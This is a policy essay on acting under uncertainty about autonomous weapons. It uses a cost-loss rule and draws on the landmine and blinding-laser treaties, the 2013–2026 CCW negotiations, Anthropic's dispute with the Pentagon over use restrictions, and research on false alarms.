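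With the same invented numbers, a measure that prevented a quarter of the harm from autonomous weapons would be worth taking at a probability of 26 percent, because it would avoid an expected 1.3 units of harm at a cost of 1. At 7 percent, the bottom of that estimate's range, it would avoid only 0.35 units and would not be worth taking. A measure that prevented all the harm would be worth taking even at 7 percent.

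The deadline matters less for deciding whether to act than for judging whether the warning was accurate. If ten armies use these weapons routinely in 2033 rather than 2031, the warning will have been wrong, but most of the preparation will still be useful. If the annual risk stayed constant, a 26 percent risk over five years would be a 45 percent risk over ten.

### Where the rule breaks down

The rule works well for fruit growers because they know what protection costs and how much they could lose. For weapons, none of the inputs is known that well, and modest changes to them can reverse the answer.

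| Case | Cost | Loss | Share of harm prevented | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The measure always works | 1 | 20 | 100 percent | 5 percent |
| It prevents a quarter of the harm | 1 | 20 | 25 percent | 20 percent |
| The loss is smaller than feared | 1 | 8 | 25 percent | 50 percent |
| Restraint also weakens the army | 3 | 20 | 25 percent | 60 percent |
| The likeliest users ignore the rules | 1 | 20 | 5 percent | Never |

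People disagree about how harmful the spread of autonomous weapons would be. The Red Cross wants to ban all autonomous weapons that target people or are unpredictable, according to The Citizen's *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (2026). Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, sees a legitimate case for using fully autonomous weapons against foreign adversaries and gives Russia's invasion of Ukraine as an example. For a Ukrainian commander who is losing pilots, getting such weapons for his own army is partly a gain.

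Enormous losses cause the opposite problem. If the estimated loss is 10,000 units, a measure that prevents a quarter of it is worth taking even if the loss has only a 0.04 percent chance of happening, so almost any frightening story would justify action. An opponent could tell an equally frightening story about a war lost through restraint. A claim about the size of the loss therefore needs as much evidence as a claim about its probability.

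Restraint can also become riskier. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty, and they had concluded they might need mines to slow an invasion.

When rivals don't comply, a treaty prevents less harm and puts its members at greater risk, because they may face an enemy armed with weapons they have given up. Still, a treaty can restrain countries that haven't joined it. Huxiu's *致命自主武器管控谈判破裂，美俄联手删除人类审查条款* (2026) paraphrases a Red Cross disarmament adviser who argues that the bans on landmines and cluster munitions made even non-members reluctant to use them. The United States never joined the landmine treaty but used almost no anti-personnel mines in the two decades after it took effect. But Russia, another non-member, has laid mines across much of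 Ukraine. Russia is also the country most likely to use autonomous weapons routinely, so a treaty would probably have the least effect on the non-member whose restraint would matter most.

### Lead time: landmines and blinding lasers

A treaty takes years, so a government that waits until a warning is certain may have no time left to act on it.

The landmine ban shows how fast diplomacy can move. In May 1996, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement that restricts particular weapons, met in Geneva and tightened its rules on mines but could not agree to ban them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to write a ban outside the convention and return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign it. In December 1997, 122 states signed. The treaty took effect in March 1999, less than three years after the CCW members failed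 to agree on a ban.

The organizers of the Ottawa mine treaty saved time by letting only willing states set the terms. The final negotiating conference could decide by a two-thirds vote, so no country had a veto, and the United States withdrew when it didn't get the exceptions it wanted. Mines were also a familiar weapon that had done harm for decades, and by common estimates they were killing or injuring about 2,000 people a month, so the treaty was not a response to a forecast.

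Blinding lasers are the better precedent for acting on a warning. Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue in 1986, and in October 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a protocol that bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. No army was known to have used such a weapon in war, although the United States had several laser weapons in development and a Chinese company was already marketing one. The protocol took effect in July 1998.

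Governments had little to lose from this ban because it covers one narrow purpose and still lets armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, uses that are far more valuable to them. Autonomous weapons are harder to ban because terminal guidance and target selection can use the same hardware, and armies at war want both.

Even the laser protocol took nine years from the first proposal. At that pace, talks that began in 2013 would have produced a ban on autonomous weapons in 2022, before the first well-supported reports of drones that hunted people.

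### Thirteen years of talks

The convention's members agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and first met to do so the following May. In 2023, they told a group of government experts to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be legally binding. The Dutch chair has circulated draft texts since 2024. In September 2025, 42 countries called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and by September 2026 more than 70 supported negotiating from it, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

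The text became weaker as its support grew. On the last day of the experts' September 2026 session, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it behind closed doors, according to a *Washington Post* report relayed by Prokerala's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). They removed requirements that the weapons be "predictable" and "reliable" and that people review targets identified by AI before an attack. The *Post* relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. Tan (2026) adds in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* that each of the two delegations had about 10 lawyers, and that smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

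### The November 2026 conference

The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on November 16, 2026. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes his deadline in one place as being for a binding deal and in another as being for the start of negotiations. Neither happened in time, and Guterres leaves office at the end of the year.

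Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations on AI weapons and a draft protocol within 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). In late October, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

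Many governments, but not all, supported binding rules. Stop Killer Robots, the campaign for a ban, announced midway through the week that *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The legal news site Jurist describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one, a weaker commitment. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, while most governments replied that those laws were not written for machines that decide whom to attack. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

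Any one of the 128 parties could block an agreement. The most detailed account of the bargaining is Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week, but by Thursday evening other delegations had put its main parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the chair's side proposed a "framework protocol", but nobody seemed able to explain the term.

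The supporters of a treaty gave up one point after another during the night. The protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its delegates reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The conference ended after 4 a.m.

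The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and must then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, called this a significant achievement. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swiss government statement that describes the mandate as a step forward. It is a small step forward. In 2023 the experts had to formulate elements of an instrument, and now they have to write the instrument itself. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate binding law.

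Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) cites a report in *The Guardian* that the convention has produced no new law on weapons in 30 years. A 2003 protocol requires countries to clear unexploded munitions after a war, but the last new restriction on using a weapon was the 1996 agreement on mines.

### What the calendar means for a warning about 2031

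If everything now goes well, the experts will finish on time, Russia and the United States will drop their objections, and the members will adopt a binding protocol in November 2028. If that protocol takes as long to come into force as the laser protocol did, it will become law in about September 2031, four months before the warning's deadline. If the risk is spread evenly over the five years, about 95 percent of it will have passed before the protocol takes effect.

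A treaty outside the convention could come sooner. If dissatisfied governments started now and matched the pace of the Ottawa process, they would sign in mid-2028 and have a treaty in force by September 2029. The News International reports that some observers and former military officers are already urging states to consider this route. Such a treaty would almost certainly begin without Russia and the United States. A government therefore has to choose between a slow process that includes the main developers, each with a veto, and a faster one that may not bind them.

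A five-year warning can justify an early decision even when it is probably wrong, if the response would take about as long as the time left. An action that takes five years has to start now to affect the outcome by the deadline, while one that takes six months, such as a change to police rules, can wait for better evidence.

### Acting too early and too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to most new technologies. While a technology is new, governments can change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and institutions depend on it, which makes it hard to change.

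The case against early rules is serious. A treaty written in 2017 around the jets and tanks that Noel Sharkey described to the House of Lords would not have covered the small drones that reached the front instead. An overly broad ban could have outlawed the automatic guns that protect ships from missiles. Amodei makes a related argument about laws on AI models. He writes that Anthropic's own fixed lists of safety requirements have tended to direct effort to things that turn out to matter little, while missing some of the largest risks. Such laws would regulate his company, but his example also reflects poorly on the company's foresight, since it wrote those lists itself.

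Rules are harder to agree on once governments already use the weapon. Russia had been attacking Ukraine with V2U drones for more than a year when it refused to negotiate in Geneva. By 2026, an agreement would have required Russia to give up a weapon it was using in a war, rather than one that was still only a possibility, as in 2013.

Lawmakers can avoid part of the dilemma by regulating what a weapon does rather than how it works. The laser protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, whatever their type. Similarly, a ban on weapons that select people as targets would cover quadcopters, sentry guns and machines nobody has built yet, but not missile defenses. Such wording allows for uncertainty about the technology, but it doesn't solve the problem of governments that want these weapons.

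### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Another risk of acting on a warning that proves wrong is that people may ignore the next one. The best evidence on this comes from weather warnings and is mixed.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that American tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people in areas where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, other things being equal. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, found that a county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether people reported taking shelter. Most had no accurate idea of the rate. Death counts are more reliable than self-reports, so the first result deserves somewhat more weight, although areas with many false alarms may differ in ways the researchers could not measure.

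An experiment suggests that warnings work better when they include a probability. In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), volunteers decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Very high false-alarm rates led to worse decisions, but cutting the rate slightly made no significant difference. Telling people the probability of frost improved their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

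Diplomats differ from tornado survivors, and a five-year warning gives people far less feedback than a one-hour warning. Even so, a modest loss of trust can matter in a close case. Suppose a false alarm adds a loss of 0.5 units because later warnings get less attention. The probability needed to justify the measure that prevents a quarter of the harm then rises from 20 to 27 percent, just above the estimate for autonomous weapons. Campaigners can probably limit this loss by giving a probability instead of calling the danger certain.

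### Anthropic's attempt to set limits by contract

A supplier can refuse certain uses of its product without waiting for a treaty or a law. In 2026 Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use the company's AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1, and on October 13 the company asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

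The courts have disagreed. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, and that ruling still stood in mid-November.

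That argument shows a basic problem with limits set by contract. If a company can't enforce its conditions, it is relying on the customer's promise. If it can, for example by changing how its model behaves, it might also disable a system that soldiers depend on, and a defense ministry has reason to fear this whether or not it agrees with the conditions.

A supplier's contract also restricts only its own products. No AI company's terms would have stopped Russia's drone developers, who can use free vision software. Contract limits could matter more for surveillance, because reading millions of messages takes a capable language model. But an agency that lost access to Claude could switch to a competitor's model or one that anyone can download.

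Public law would avoid some of these problems because it binds every supplier. Amodei's essay proposes banning fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, including in police work, and stopping agencies from buying Americans' personal data in bulk from private companies. It also suggests that a court or legal review panel could hold an "off switch" for autonomous weapons, which would give a public body, rather than a company, the power to stop them.

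### Comparing steps by cost and reversibility

| Step | Cost if the warning is wrong | How a government can undo it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish figures on use and accidents | Low | Stop publishing | Prevents little harm by itself |
| Ban autonomous weapons in policing | Very low while police don't rely on them | Pass a new law | Does not affect wars |
| Accept limits in a supplier's contract | Low, if other suppliers exist | Change supplier | Covers one company's products |
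| Require human judgment by military directive | Slower use of new weapons | Issue a new directive | Can disappear when a war begins |
| Build defenses against drones | High, but useful against piloted drones too | Stop spending; past costs are lost | Attackers adapt |
| Join a treaty against weapons that target people | Possibly high for states with hostile neighbors | Withdraw after a notice period | Main developers may stay out |

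Cheap measures can pass the cost-loss rule even if they achieve little. A measure that costs 0.05 units and prevents 5 percent of a 20-unit loss has a threshold of 5 percent, the same as one that costs 1 unit and prevents all of it. A ban on autonomous weapons in policing is probably the clearest case, because no American police force would have to give up anything it depends on. Defenses against drones pass because piloted drones already kill soldiers and civilians every day, so the money is useful even if the warning about autonomous weapons is completely wrong.

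A policy that is easy to reverse can be dropped if the warning behind it proves false, but it offers weaker protection if the warning proves true. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is an example. It requires some of the same human checks that American diplomats helped to delete in Geneva, but President Trump ordered a rewrite in June. The rewrite was due within 90 days and was still unpublished in late September, according to Tan. A rule that one order can change is easy to adopt, but other countries have little reason to rely on it.

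Treaties are harder to leave, though not impossible. A member of the landmine ban can withdraw with six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice expires, it remains bound until the war ends. Poland and its neighbors gave notice in peacetime. Ukraine, at war, announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no clause that allows this.

Writing a treaty demands far less of a government than joining one. The proposals in Geneva called for 25 or 30 days of meetings in all, and any government could have taken part and then declined to sign. Since a treaty takes years to write, starting early keeps the option open, which is worthwhile even for a government that puts the risk well below 26 percent. A government that already expects to refuse may disagree, because a finished treaty would put pressure on it to comply whether it signed or not.
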